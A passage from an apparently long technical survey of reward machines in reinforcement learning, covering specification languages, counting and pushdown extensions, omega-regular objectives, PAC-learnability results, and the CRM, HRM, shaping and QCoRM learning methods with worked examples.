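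The translation first uses a standard method to turn each formula into a deterministic finite automaton, which reads a sequence of events and accepts it if the formula holds. It then combines the automata into one machine that runs them side by side. Each state of this machine records the state of every automaton, and the machine's output is the sum of the rewards $r_k$ for the automata that have just moved to, or remained in, an accepting state. Camacho and colleagues proved that the resulting machine gives exactly the rewards in the specification.

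The machine can be very large. An automaton's size may be doubly exponential in the length of its formula, although Camacho and colleagues report that existing tools work well in practice. Combining automata multiplies their sizes, so ten formulas whose automata have four states each could produce a machine with $4^{10}$ states, or about a million. This is an upper limit, and many combinations may never occur, but a one-page specification can still give the agent far more product states to learn about than its author expects.

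Some languages that translate into reward machines are harder to use than others. In LTL for finite runs, for example, the coffee task again needs an extra clause so that the robot is not rewarded twice. The clause requires that once the robot has coffee, it reaches the office only at the last step.

### SPECTRL: from a specification to a shaped reward

Translating a formula into a machine that pays 1 at the end leaves the reward sparse. Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani (2020), in *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, built a compiler called SPECTRL that also works out partial credit. It is meant for robots with continuous positions, where "how close" has a natural meaning. Their running example is a robot that has to reach place $q$ and then place $p$, while avoiding an obstacle $O$ and keeping some fuel:

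```
achieve (reach q; reach p) ensuring (avoid O and fuel > 0)
```

The language has four constructions: achieve a condition, do a task while ensuring a condition, do two tasks in sequence, and do either of two tasks. For each basic condition, the user supplies a number that is positive exactly when the condition holds. For "reach $q$", the number is 1 minus the distance to $q$, and for "avoid $O$", it is the distance to $O$. When two conditions are joined by "and", the result is the smaller of their numbers, and when they are joined by "or", it is the larger.

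SPECTRL compiles the specification into a task monitor, an automaton with registers, which are variables that store real numbers. In the example, four registers record how close the robot has come to $q$, how close it has come to $p$, its smallest distance from the obstacle so far, and its lowest fuel level so far. Suppose their final values are 0.8, 0.5, 0.3, and 2. The final reward is the smallest of these, 0.3, so the robot could improve its score only by staying farther from the obstacle.

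The agent has extra actions for changing the monitor's state, so the policy also chooses when to change it. This is useful because the robot counts as being at $q$ once it is within a distance of 1, but it may do better to go closer before treating that subtask as done.

A run that doesn't finish the task would have a reward of minus infinity, which gives the agent nothing to learn from. SPECTRL replaces this with

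$$\tilde R_s = \max_j \alpha(s_j, q_T, v_j) + 2C_u(d_{q_T} - D) + C_\ell$$

Here $q_T$ is the monitor state in which the run ended, and $\alpha$ measures how close the robot came to leaving it, given its position $s_j$ and the register values $v_j$ at each step spent there. The depth $d_{q_T}$ is the length of the longest path from the start to $q_T$, and $D$ is the greatest depth in the monitor. $C_u$ is an upper bound on the size of $\alpha$, and $C_\ell$ is a lower bound on the reward of any finished run.

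The formula gives each depth its own band of scores. With $D = 3$, $C_u = 10$ and $C_\ell = -10$, runs that end at depth 0 score between −80 and −60, runs at depth 1 between −60 and −40, runs at depth 2 between −40 and −20, and finished runs above −10. Within a band, a run scores higher the closer it came to the next stage. The robot therefore always gains by completing another subtask, and can't make up for a missed one by staying close to completing it.

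Jothimurugan and colleagues proved that if one run has a higher reward than another before shaping, it also does after shaping. This preserves the best policy when the environment is deterministic. When the environment is random, a policy's score is an average over many runs, and shaping changes how much the runs' rewards differ, so a different policy may have the highest average. Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy in both kinds of environment.

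The SPECTRL experiments tested seven specifications on a simulated robot moving in a two-dimensional plane, with up to five places to visit in order. SPECTRL learned policies that succeeded at least 97% of the time. Two rival methods did badly on the longer sequences, but their policies received only the robot's position and fuel as input, so their actions could not depend on whether the robot had already visited an earlier place. Part of SPECTRL's advantage therefore came from having a memory. A version of SPECTRL without reward shaping is a more informative comparison because it had the same memory. It could learn only if it happened to try a policy that finished the task, so shaping mattered most for the longest sequences.

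### What a finite machine cannot express

Reward machines can distinguish two histories only if a regular expression can, because regular expressions and finite automata describe the same sets of sequences, called the regular languages. These can express sequences, loops, conditions and prohibitions, but not unbounded counting.

Suppose the robot has to collect every cup it finds and then deliver exactly that number to the office. A machine with 50 states must be in the same state for at least two of the 51 possible counts from 0 to 50. From then on it treats those two histories alike, so it will reward the wrong number of deliveries in at least one of them. If the robot can carry at most ten cups, a finite machine can handle the task with a state for each count.

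Bester, Rosman and colleagues (2023), in *Counting Reward Automata*, add counters, which let the machine express any reward function that a formal language can describe. They say this doesn't make the automaton itself more complex. Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues (2025), in *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning*, object that counters can greatly increase the resources needed for learning. Both can be true because a diagram with two states and a counter is small, but the counter's value is part of the product state, so the agent may have to learn about each possible value separately.

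Varricchione and colleagues propose adding a stack instead. A stack is a memory in which the machine can read and remove only the item it added last. In their example, an agent has to find treasure in a maze and return by exactly the route it came:

1. On the way in, the machine puts each move on the stack: up, up, left.
2. When the agent reaches the treasure, the machine changes state.
3. On the way back, the agent has to reverse the move on top, so it first goes right. The machine then removes "left", leaving "up" on top.
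4. The agent completes the task when the stack is empty and it has reached the exit.

No finite machine can do this for routes of arbitrary length. *Hierarchies of Reward Machines* lets one machine call another, but these calls can't fully replace a stack because no machine may call itself, even indirectly.

The number of cases a policy must distinguish depends on how much of the stack it takes as input. There are $4^{20}$ sequences of 20 moves, about 1.1 trillion, and a policy that takes the whole stack as input may need a separate entry for each one that can occur. But on the way back, the top move alone determines what to do, so a policy that takes only the top of the stack as input has to distinguish five cases: the four directions and an empty stack.

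This made a large difference in experiments on mazes of 5 by 5, 10 by 10 and 20 by 20 cells. Q-learning given the top move learned the task in all three, but given the whole stack it learned only the smallest. Q-learning with a counting automaton also learned only the smallest. The automaton had to store the route as one enormous number, and updating it took so many operations that episodes probably ran out of time. The maze is therefore close to a worst case for counters. In a task from Bester and colleagues, where the agent has to see one letter as many times as it has seen another, the best counting agent and the best stack agent did about equally well.

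A stack can also work better than a memory that the agent has to learn. In one continuous task, the agent had to touch eight numbered balls and then touch an "odd" or "even" ball for each, in reverse order. Varricchione and colleagues compared PPO using the machine with PPO using a recurrent network. In the larger of two arenas, only the agent with the machine learned to complete the task.

Hiding most of the stack can lead to worse decisions. For example, a delivery robot that sees only the next stop may choose a shop that is far from the following stop. Varricchione and colleagues give a test for whether the top $k$ items are enough, but it requires first solving the full problem with a limit on the stack's size. A designer who can do that has little need for the learning algorithm, so in practice the designer will have to judge from the task whether $k$ items are enough.

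### Numeric rewards

*Numeric Reward Machines* (Levina, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) addresses a different restriction. A simple reward machine takes only true-or-false events as input, so it can register that the robot has reached the gold but not that it is getting closer. The paper's numeric machine still changes state on true-or-false events and can't count any further than an ordinary one, but after each step it gives a reward of $-d$, where $d$ is the distance to the current target. Another version gives a fixed reward $r$ for each step that brings the agent closer and a larger reward $R$ on arrival.

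Both learned faster than an ordinary reward machine with automatic shaping on an open 41-by-41 grid with up to three kinds of object to visit in order. However, these rewards can change which policy is best. If the agent may go to either of two targets in opposite corners, every step brings it closer to one of them, so it can earn $r$ forever by walking back and forth, for a discounted total of $r/(1-\gamma)$. The agent prefers to arrive only if this total is less than $R$. With $R = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, $r$ has to be below 0.1.

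The $-d$ version has a similar problem when there are several targets in a row. Levina and colleagues found that it missed the shortest route until they raised the final reward to 10,000 for two targets and 100,000 for three. They leave the cause open, but a likely one is that reaching a target increases the agent's penalty, which then depends on the distance to the next target. Suppose the next target is 30 steps away and $\gamma = 0.9$. If the agent steps back and forth beside the first target forever, its discounted penalties total about 15. If it goes on to the second, they total about 180, so the final reward must be very large to make going on the better choice.

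### Tasks without a last step

Everything so far concerns runs that end, or rewards that the agent can collect along the way. LTL in its original form describes infinite runs, which makes learning harder. A finite run can show that the robot has reached the office, but not that it never will. It can show that the robot has violated "never break a decoration", but not that the robot will always obey it. For "visit A again and again, forever", a finite run can show neither success nor failure.

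Automata for infinite runs therefore need a different acceptance rule. A Büchi automaton accepts a run if it passes through an accepting state infinitely often. The sets of infinite runs that such automata can describe are called the omega-regular languages, and they include everything LTL can express and more.

Some of these automata are nondeterministic, which means a run can depend on a guess about the future. If the task is to make a pendulum eventually stay upright forever, a successful run must include a guess, at some point, that the pendulum has fallen for the last time. Nothing that has happened so far can confirm that guess. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) uses limit-deterministic Büchi automata, which restrict the guessing to one part of the automaton. In the pendulum example, the agent can make the guess by taking an extra action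 that means "from now on it stays up". If the pendulum falls after that, the run fails.

The other difficulty is choosing a reward. With the obvious choice, a reward of 1 for each visit to an accepting state, discounting favours frequent visits over guaranteed ones. Suppose one policy visits A every 100 steps without fail, while another has a 0.5 probability of visiting A at every step forever and otherwise never visits it. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the second policy has an expected discounted return of 5 and the first about 1, although the first satisfies the formula with probability 1 and the second with probability only 0.5.

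*Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2018) solves this by turning the task into reaching an added goal state, which gives the only reward. Each accepting transition has a small chance of moving the agent there, so a run with infinitely many accepting transitions is certain to reach the goal eventually. But if that chance is 1 in 100, the agent needs 100 such transitions on average before it receives any reward. *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2020) identifies this delay as the method's main drawback and proposes a shaped reward that arrives sooner.

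Other papers connect these objectives to reward machines. *Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (2023) combines a Büchi condition with an ordinary discounted reward. If the condition has enough weight, the agent gives it priority and collects only as much reward as it allows, for example by patrolling forever while using as little energy as possible. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* (2024) translates any omega-regular objective into a reward machine whose long-run average reward per step has the same optimal policies. In general, this machine is exponentially large. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) also uses average reward, which suits tasks that continue without a break.

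### Which LTL objectives an agent can learn with guarantees

The 2024 translation guarantees an optimal policy only in the limit of unlimited experience. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) proved that for most LTL formulas, no algorithm can be probably approximately correct (PAC) without further assumptions. For any chosen $\epsilon$ and $\delta$, a PAC algorithm must produce a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best with probability at least $1-\delta$, after a finite number of steps that it can calculate in advance. The calculation may use the number of states and actions but not the unknown transition probabilities.

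They proved that an LTL objective is PAC-learnable if and only if the formula is finitary, meaning that for some fixed $H$, the first $H$ steps of any run determine whether the formula holds. "Deliver the coffee within 500 steps" is finitary, but "eventually deliver the coffee" is not.

The proof rests on pairs of environments that are almost impossible to tell apart. Imagine a room with two buttons. Each press of the right button has a small probability $p$ of opening a door to the goal, and each press of the wrong one has the same probability of dropping the agent into a pit for good. Otherwise nothing happens. An agent that always presses the right button reaches the goal with probability 1, however small $p$ is, and one that always presses the wrong button never does. After $N$ presses, the probability of having seen anything happen is

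$$1 - (1-p)^N$$

If $p$ is one in a billion, then after a million presses there is a 99.9% chance that the agent has seen nothing and has to guess. More presses would help in this room, but for any number fixed in advance, there is another room with a $p$ too small for that number to be enough. The same problem arises with these two buttons when the task is "never fall into the pit".

LTL can still be useful for learning despite this result. For example, if the designer knows that every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.01, 459 presses give a 99% chance of seeing a given one occur. Q-learning can also still converge in the limit, but it never reaches a point where it can stop and guarantee that its policy is nearly optimal.

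Another option is to change the objective. In 2017 Michael Littman and colleagues proposed geometric LTL, in which "eventually" and "always" have a small chance of expiring at each step. "Eventually deliver the coffee" then means delivering it before a random deadline. In the room with two buttons, suppose $p$ is one in a billion and the chance of expiry is 1% per step. Even the best policy then succeeds only about once in ten million attempts, so a wrong guess barely lowers the chance of success and any policy is close to optimal.

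*Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) generalised this reasoning. An objective is PAC-learnable if, for every $\epsilon$, there is a step after which nothing can change a run's score by more than $\epsilon$. Discounted reward machines meet this condition. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, for example, all the rewards after step 66 add up to less than 0.01. Geometric LTL is PAC-learnable too. However, the paper's definition of PAC-learnable does not require the number of steps to be reasonable, so an objective can satisfy it and still take far too long to learn in practice.

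Discounting and expiry also change the agent's objective. Suppose a short route to the office takes 10 steps and succeeds 90% of the time, while a safe one takes 100 steps and always succeeds. The safe route is better under ordinary LTL. With a 1% chance of expiry per step, the short route succeeds about 81% of the time and the safe one about 37%, so the short route is better under geometric LTL. It is also better under a reward machine with a discount factor of 0.99. A designer who cares mainly about safety would have to lower the chance of expiry or raise the discount factor, which lengthens the horizon and slows learning.

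### When a richer language is worth its cost

Most real tasks have some limit on their length, so a finite machine can express them even if the unlimited version would need a more powerful one. Which machine to use depends on how many states the finite one would need. Counting ten cups takes only one state per count, so a counter would add little. Retracing up to 20 moves could take more than a trillion states, so a stack is useful even though the route has a limit. The stack helps only if the policy can act well on the top few items, since otherwise the agent faces the same trillion cases as different stack contents.

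A stack or counter can also help an agent handle longer tasks than it trained on. Varricchione and colleagues trained robots on four deliveries and tested them on eight. The robots that combined the stack with options learned to complete the longer task, because the next stop on the stack required the same behaviour in both tasks.

Distances and other numbers are worth adding when the agent would otherwise wander for a long time between events. The designer should then check that the agent can't get more reward by staying near a target than by finishing the task, or use potential-based shaping, which prevents this.

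Objectives over infinite runs suit only systems that operate without end and for which any finite deadline would be arbitrary. For a patrol robot, "visit A infinitely often" is probably weaker than what the owner wants, because a robot that waits a year between rounds still satisfies it. "Visit A at least once an hour during each shift" is closer to the real requirement. It is also finitary, so an agent can learn it with a guarantee, and a finite reward machine with a clock can express it.

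## Learning algorithms that use a reward machine's structure

The simplest way to learn from a reward machine is to run an ordinary learning algorithm on the product states. Toro Icarte and colleagues treat this as a baseline and propose three methods that also use the machine's transitions: counterfactual experience (CRM), a hierarchical method (HRM) and automated reward shaping.

### The cross-product baseline

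For Q-learning, the only change is that the table has an entry for each combination of environment state, machine state and action. If action $a$ takes the agent from $\langle s,u\rangle$ to $\langle s',u'\rangle$ with reward $r$, the update is

$$Q(s,u,a) \leftarrow Q(s,u,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',u',a') - Q(s,u,a)\right]$$

Like ordinary Q-learning, this converges to an optimal policy under the usual conditions. The baseline also works with on-policy algorithms.

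The baseline's weakness is that it learns about each machine state separately. A robot may have crossed the office floor a hundred times without coffee, but its entries for crossing the same floor with coffee still have their starting values.

### Counterfactual experience

CRM uses the fact that the floor is the same whether or not the robot has coffee. When action $a$ takes the robot from $s$ to $s'$ and causes the events $\sigma$, CRM looks up what the machine would have done in every machine state $\bar u$ and produces one training example for each:

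$$\langle s,\bar u\rangle,\; a,\; \delta_r(\bar u,\sigma),\; \langle s',\delta_u(\bar u,\sigma)\rangle \quad \text{for every } \bar u \in U$$

One of these examples is what really happened, and the others are counterfactual. The agent applies the baseline's update to all of them.

Suppose the robot has no coffee and moves east into the office. This one step gives two examples:

| Machine state | Reward | Next machine state |
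|---|---|---|
| $u_0$, no coffee (real) | 0 | $u_0$ |
| $u_1$, has coffee (counterfactual) | 1 | end |

If all estimates start at 0 and the learning rate is 0.5, the counterfactual example raises the estimate for "move east here with coffee" to 0.5. The robot has learned the last move of a delivery without ever holding coffee. As it keeps wandering, value spreads back from the office through the other estimates for $u_1$, so the robot may learn the whole route from the coffee to the office before it first finds the coffee.

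The random walk described earlier has a one in ten chance of reaching the coffee and the same chance of then reaching the office, so the baseline gets its first reward after about a hundred episodes. If the chance of reaching the office directly from the start is also one in ten, CRM produces its first example with a reward of 1 after about ten episodes.

Toro Icarte and colleagues proved that tabular Q-learning with CRM converges to an optimal policy, provided the agent keeps visiting every state-action pair. The counterfactual examples do not bias the estimates because the next environment state in each one still comes from the true probabilities $p(s'|s,a)$. CRM needs an off-policy algorithm because the agent's policy did not produce these examples. With DQN or DDPG, they go into the replay buffer along with the real ones, and convergence is not guaranteed.

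CRM grew out of Q-learning for reward machines (QRM), which Toro Icarte and colleagues proposed in 2018. QRM makes the same updates but keeps a separate Q-function for each machine state:

$$Q_u(s,a) \leftarrow Q_u(s,a) + \alpha\left[\delta_r(u,\sigma) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{\delta_u(u,\sigma)}(s',a') - Q_u(s,a)\right]$$

QRM and CRM are identical when Q-values are stored in tables, so QRM has the same guarantee. With neural networks, QRM trains one network per machine state, while CRM trains a single network that takes the machine state as an input. This makes CRM much easier to add to existing algorithms. Toro Icarte and colleagues tested CRM with DDPG but found it unclear how to combine QRM with DDPG.

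Both methods can also share experience between tasks. In the 2018 example, the robot learns three office tasks whose machines have 13 states in total, and each step updates all 13 Q-functions. If the robot enters the office while patrolling, it also learns something about deliveries.

A related method, hindsight experience replay, relabels past steps with goals that the agent happened to reach. It can learn a policy that generalises to new goals, whereas CRM learns only about the machines the designer has supplied. But CRM can handle tasks that a single goal state can't express, such as reaching one ball without touching any others.

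### When counterfactual examples are wrong

CRM assumes that the machine state has no effect on how the environment behaves. If carrying coffee made the robot slower, for example, a step taken without coffee would be poor evidence of how the same step would go with coffee.

The assumption also fails when the agent uses things up. In *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Unordered Tasks*, Levina, Pappas and colleagues (2025) describe an agent that collects boxes from a grid, leaving each box's cell empty. If the agent enters an emptied cell again, CRM generates a false example in which the box is still to be collected but entering its cell achieves nothing. In their experiments, CRM therefore simulates only machine states that the agent can still reach, so it has fewer examples to learn from as the episode goes on.

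*Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) deals with environments where the automaton's state is meant to affect what happens. In one, a certain pattern of traffic lights attracts more cars to a road, and in another, a sequence of gene modifications lets a patient recover without medicine. The agent can still use counterfactual examples, but only for automaton states in which the environment behaves as it does in the current one.

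When the agent knew the true automaton, this restricted version raised Q-learning's average score over the first 100,000 steps by 16.2 points in the traffic task and 3.4 in the therapy task, where the maximum score is 100. Each experiment had 50 runs. The gain was probably larger in the traffic task because each step there updated 5.7 automaton states on average, compared with 2.3 in the therapy task.

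CRM also extends to machines with clocks. *About Time* (Roy, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) adds timing conditions to reward machines, such as requiring a taxi to pick up its passenger within 14 time units. The agent chooses how long to wait before each action, and one real step supplies examples for other clock readings and waiting times. These examples consistently increased returns. They are especially useful here because clocks enlarge the product state space. With a limit of 14, a single clock that counts whole units has 16 values to distinguish (0 to 14, and "more than 14").

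### One option for each transition

HRM turns the machine into a set of options. For each pair of machine states $u$ and $g$ where some event moves the machine from $u$ to $g$, the agent learns an option that tries to cause that transition. The option can start whenever the machine is in $u$ and stops when the machine leaves $u$ or the episode ends. For the coffee machine, the useful options are "get coffee" and "go to the office". The agent learns the policy of each option from its own reward:

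$$r_{u,g} = \begin{cases} \delta_r(u,\sigma) + r^+ & \text{if the machine moves from } u \text{ to } g \\ \delta_r(u,\sigma) + r^- & \text{if it moves from } u \text{ to any other state} \\ \delta_r(u,\sigma) & \text{if it stays in } u \end{cases}$$

The designer chooses the bonus $r^+$ and the penalty $r^-$, which were 1 and 0 in the grid experiments. After every step, the agent uses counterfactual experience to update every option by ordinary Q-learning on these rewards. On the step where the machine leaves $u$, the new estimate is just $r_{u,g}$. A high-level policy over the product states chooses which option to run and learns from the machine's original reward with the usual update for options.

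HRM can settle on a suboptimal policy even when it stores its values in tables, for the same reason that Dietterich's robot chose the wrong door. Suppose there are two coffee machines. The nearer one is 4 steps from the robot and 14 from the office, and the other is 6 steps from both the robot and the office. The best route uses the farther machine and takes 12 steps instead of 18. But the option "get coffee" earns its bonus of 1 as soon as the robot has coffee. At a discount factor of 0.9, the bonus is worth $0.9^3 \approx 0.73$ at the nearer machine and $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$ at the farther one, so the robot goes to the nearer one. The high-level policy can't correct this because it chooses only the option "get coffee", not which machine to use.

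How much a detour lowers a policy's score depends on the metric. Toro Icarte and colleagues give the example of a policy that takes 104 steps where the best takes 100. It earns 96% as much reward per step but only 66% as much discounted return with a discount factor of 0.9, so they report reward per step in their experiments.

*Non-asymptotic Convergence of Average-reward Q-learning with Options* (Saha, Deb and colleagues, 2026) provides a guarantee for the high-level part of this kind of learning in tasks that never end. With a fixed set of options, the expected squared error in the Q-values falls roughly in proportion to $1/k$, where $k$ is the number of iterations. The paper applies this result to hierarchical reward machines. The resulting policy is the best only among those that choose between the given options, so the robot would still go to the wrong coffee machine. The algorithms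 also update every state-option pair at each iteration, which a robot learning only from its own steps can't do.

### Automated reward shaping

Shaping uses the machine to work out intermediate rewards. As in all potential-based shaping, the agent receives an added reward for each step, here computed from a potential $\Phi$ that depends only on the machine state:

$$r' = r + \gamma\,\Phi(u') - \Phi(u)$$

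To find the potentials, Toro Icarte and colleagues treat the machine itself as a small decision problem in which the agent can choose any event at any time. Value iteration, which repeats the following calculation until the numbers stop changing, then gives a value for each machine state:

$$v(u) = \max_\sigma \left[\delta_r(u,\sigma) + \gamma\,v(\delta_u(u,\sigma))\right]$$

The potential is $\Phi(u) = -v(u)$, and 0 for terminal states. The calculation uses no information about the environment, so it requires a simple reward machine.

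At a discount factor of 0.9, the coffee machine has $v(u_1) = 1$, because the right event immediately gives a reward of 1, and $v(u_0) = 0.9$, because that reward is one event further away. The potentials are therefore −0.9 before the agent gets the coffee and −1 after. In the table, "wait" means any step that leaves the machine state unchanged.

| Step | Original reward | Added reward |
|---|---|---|
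| Wait without coffee | 0 | 0.9 × (−0.9) + 0.9 = 0.09 |
| Collect the coffee | 0 | 0.9 × (−1) + 0.9 = 0 |
| Wait with coffee | 0 | 0.9 × (−1) + 1 = 0.1 |
| Break a decoration without coffee | 0 | 0 + 0.9 = 0.9 |
| Break a decoration with coffee | 0 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Deliver the coffee | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |

It may seem strange that collecting the coffee earns nothing extra while breaking a decoration earns 0.9. But over a whole episode of $T$ steps, all the potentials in between cancel out:

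$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\left[\gamma\,\Phi(u_{t+1}) - \Phi(u_t)\right] = \gamma^T\Phi(u_T) - \Phi(u_0) = 0 - (-0.9) = 0.9$$

A robot that breaks a decoration on its first step gets the 0.9 at once. A robot that wanders forever without coffee gets 0.09 per step, for a discounted total of 0.09/(1 − 0.9) = 0.9. If the robot collects the coffee on its third step and delivers it on its sixth, the added rewards come to 0.09 + 0.081 + 0 + 0.0729 + 0.0656 + 0.5905, which is again 0.9. Every policy's return rises by the same amount, so the best policy doesn't change. Q-learning therefore keeps its convergence guarantee on the shaped rewards, with or without CRM.

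Shaping can still change how fast the agent learns. When the estimates are stored in a table, shaping has the same effect on an ε-greedy agent as adding $\Phi$ to the starting estimates and leaving the rewards unchanged. Toro Icarte and colleagues started all estimates in their grid experiments at 2, which is more than any policy can earn in the coffee task, so that the robot would try everything. With shaping, this is equivalent to starting at 1.1 without coffee and at 1 with it. These estimates are closer to the true values, so the robot needs fewer steps to correct them.

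### How the methods compared

Toro Icarte and colleagues tested the methods in two grids, where they used tables, and in two continuous environments, where they used neural networks.

In the office grid, the robot had four tasks: deliver coffee, deliver mail, deliver both, and patrol A, B, C and D, all without breaking a decoration. It switched to the next task after each episode. Over 60 runs, CRM quickly learned to do all four optimally and far outperformed the baseline. HRM learned faster than CRM at first but settled on worse policies. When the robot's only task was to deliver both coffee and mail, CRM was still best over another 60 runs, but by a smaller margin, probably because it had no experience from other tasks to reuse.

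The other grid was modelled on Minecraft. Its ten tasks involved gathering materials and making objects. To make a bridge, for example, the agent had to collect iron and wood in either order and then use a factory. The experiment used ten random maps, with six runs on each. The methods ranked as they had in the office grid, but the gaps were much larger. Rewards were so rare that the baseline was unlikely to learn the tasks.

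Shaping improved both the baseline and CRM in the grids but made HRM worse. Toro Icarte and colleagues are not certain why. Shaping slightly improved HRM under some settings of the bonus and the starting estimates, but made it worse under most.

Water world is a box of coloured balls that move and bounce off the walls. The agent is also a ball, and its ten tasks were to touch other balls in various orders. Each method used Double DQN, a refinement of DQN, and ran twice on each of ten random maps. CRM again did best when learning all ten tasks, and HRM again started faster but settled on worse policies. Shaping made every method worse. QRM performed about as well as CRM, using networks with six layers of 64 units. CRM's network had three layers and needed 1,024 units in each to match QRM.

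HalfCheetah is a simulated two-legged robot, and the agent decides how much force to apply to each of its six joints. Here the methods used DDPG, with 20 runs for each of two tasks. In one task, the robot had to run back and forth between points A and B as often as possible in 1,000 steps. By the end of training, CRM completed about 9 laps and HRM about 6. CRM learned to slow down before each turn, while HRM's options ran at full speed to the next point, so the robot overshot and lost time turning round. The baseline was no better than random after 30 million steps.

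The second task was designed to favour HRM. The robot had to run past points B, C, D and E to reach F, and it earned the reward of 1,000 only at F. Counterfactual examples are much less useful here, because the robot can't reach F by accident while still trying to reach B. HRM's options earn a bonus at every point, and running at full speed is nearly the best policy. HRM reached F in under 90 steps. CRM was unreliable, but in some runs it reached F in about 120 steps.

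The methods' inventors reported these results, but Levina and colleagues found a similar pattern on their own tasks. CRM found good policies on the tasks it could handle, the baseline was slower, and HRM often converged on worse policies.

### Running time

The experiments compare methods after equal numbers of steps in the environment. CRM and HRM do more computation per step, since CRM makes an update for every machine state and HRM makes one for every option. Toro Icarte and colleagues report these average times per run, without shaping, which made little difference:

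| Environment | Baseline | CRM | HRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office grid, one task | 2.5 seconds | 11.9 seconds | 16.1 seconds |
| Office grid, four tasks | 2.9 seconds | 32.1 seconds | 38.6 seconds |
| Minecraft-like grid, one task | 0.9 minutes | 6.3 minutes | 8.8 minutes |
| Minecraft-like grid, ten tasks | 1.3 minutes | 49.2 minutes | 62.4 minutes |
| Water world, one task | 3.1 hours | 3.4 hours | 3.8 hours |
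| Water world, ten tasks | 3.1 hours | 23.4 hours | 37.1 hours |
| HalfCheetah, laps | 7.7 hours | 6.4 hours | 5.2 hours |
| HalfCheetah, reaching F | 7.1 hours | 7.4 hours | 5.7 hours |

On a physical robot, each step is slow and causes wear, so the extra computation is usually worthwhile. It is harder to justify in a fast simulator. The baseline could take nearly 40 times as many steps as CRM in the same time on the ten Minecraft-like tasks, and it's not clear from these experiments which would then do better. More steps don't always help, though, as the baseline's failure at the laps task shows. An implementation can also run many of the extra updates in parallel.

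### Why shaping is less reliable than CRM

Shaping preserves the best policy but doesn't ensure that the agent finds it. A neural network's estimates usually start near 0. If shaping affects a network roughly as it does a table, this is like starting the estimates at −0.9 and −1 without shaping in the coffee task, which is lower than the return any policy can get. Whatever the agent tries first then looks better than the alternatives, and breaking a decoration looks best because the added reward arrives at once. This may partly explain why shaping didn't help in the continuous environments, though Toro Icarte and colleagues did not test it.

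*RECREG* (2026), which concerns agents that must obey safety rules during training, also reports problems with automated shaping. In one environment, the shaping made learning less stable and led to a suboptimal policy. In another, the agent learned the safest possible policy, which earned no reward. Shaping based on cycles improved learning in both environments, so the problem seems to be how the potentials are chosen.

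The original potentials ignore distance. The calculation treats "collect the coffee" as a single step, even if it takes 20 moves, and the potential does not change as the robot gets closer. *RM-VLM* (2026) uses a smaller discount factor in the calculation over machine states, because each transition takes many moves, and adds an estimate of how close the agent is to triggering the next transition. The result is still potential-based, so it leaves the best policies unchanged if the agent computes the potentials consistently.

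### Machines with many states

The advantage of using the machine's structure should grow with the number of machine states, because the baseline has to learn about each one separately. Lin and Zhang (2024), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Probabilistic Reward Machines*, make this precise with a measure called regret, the total reward an agent loses while learning compared with an agent that acts optimally from the start. Let $H$ be the length of an episode, $O$ the number of environment states, $A$ the number of actions and $T$ the total number of steps. A standard algorithm on the product states can't guarantee regret that grows more slowly than

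$$\sqrt{H\,|U|\,O\,A\,T}$$

where $|U|$ is the number of machine states. Lin and Zhang's algorithm removes $|U|$ from the main term, up to logarithmic factors. With 100 machine states, that is an improvement by a factor of 10. The algorithm estimates the probabilities $p(s'|s,a)$ once, from all visits to $s$, and then uses the machine to plan for every machine state. It therefore exploits the same fact as CRM.

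The bound takes this form only when $T$ is at least $H^3O^3A^2$. For an office of 100 cells with four actions and episodes of 50 steps, this is two trillion steps. The theorem explains why sharing experience should help, but it doesn't show how much it would help in a realistic amount of training.

Large machines also cause problems for CRM. If an agent can complete $N$ subtasks in any order, the machine needs at least $2^N$ states to record which ones remain. CRM generates an example for each state, so its running time grows exponentially with $N$. In Levina and colleagues' box task, ordinary reward machines ran out of memory with more than five boxes.

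Their alternative, QCoRM, learns one policy for each subtask instead of one for each machine state. A task with eight boxes and a station to take them to needs nine policies instead of several hundred. The agent chooses its next subtask using a separate table of the expected number of steps from each stage to the end of the task.

Learning subtasks separately could make QCoRM as short-sighted as HRM. To prevent this, the agent calculates the reward for each subtask only at the end of the episode, and reduces it if the episode took longer than the best so far. Suppose the robot in the example with two coffee machines has already found the 12-step route. An episode that uses the nearer machine takes 18 steps, six more than that, so Levina and colleagues' formula reduces the reward for getting coffee there from 1 to $0.9^7$, or about 0.48. At the start of the episode, this reward is worth about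 0.35, against 0.59 for the farther machine, so the robot now prefers the 12-step route.

They compared QCoRM with CRM, HRM and the baseline over ten runs per task. QCoRM did better than the others at collecting eight boxes, delivering coffee to up to six offices in any order, and touching up to five balls in water world. When HalfCheetah had to visit three positions in any order, CRM learned faster at first because it didn't have to wait for the end of an episode. With four positions, only QCoRM learned the task. When they removed the adjustment for episode length in water world, the agent settled on worse policies.

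Levina and colleagues prove that this adjustment preserves the guarantee of an optimal policy in the tabular case. However, the agent started from the same place in every experiment, which makes one policy per subtask more likely to be enough. If the best way to get coffee depends on which office comes next, a single "get coffee" policy can't be right for both offices, whereas CRM can learn a separate policy for each machine state.

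## Program-guided agents: the policy reads and carries out a program

A partial program reduces what an agent has to learn, but the agent usually has to be retrained for each new program. In program-guided reinforcement learning, a trained policy follows the program as an instruction. A robot that has practised "coffee, then office" and "mail, then office" should be able to do "mail, then coffee, then office" on its first attempt, because it has already learned every part.

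### Policy sketches

A policy sketch is a list of subtask names, such as "get coffee, go to office". Andreas, Klein and Levine (2016), in *Modular Multitask Reinforcement Learning with Policy Sketches*, trained agents on sets of tasks in which each task came with such a list. The lists did not define the names, and the agent earned no reward for finishing a subtask.

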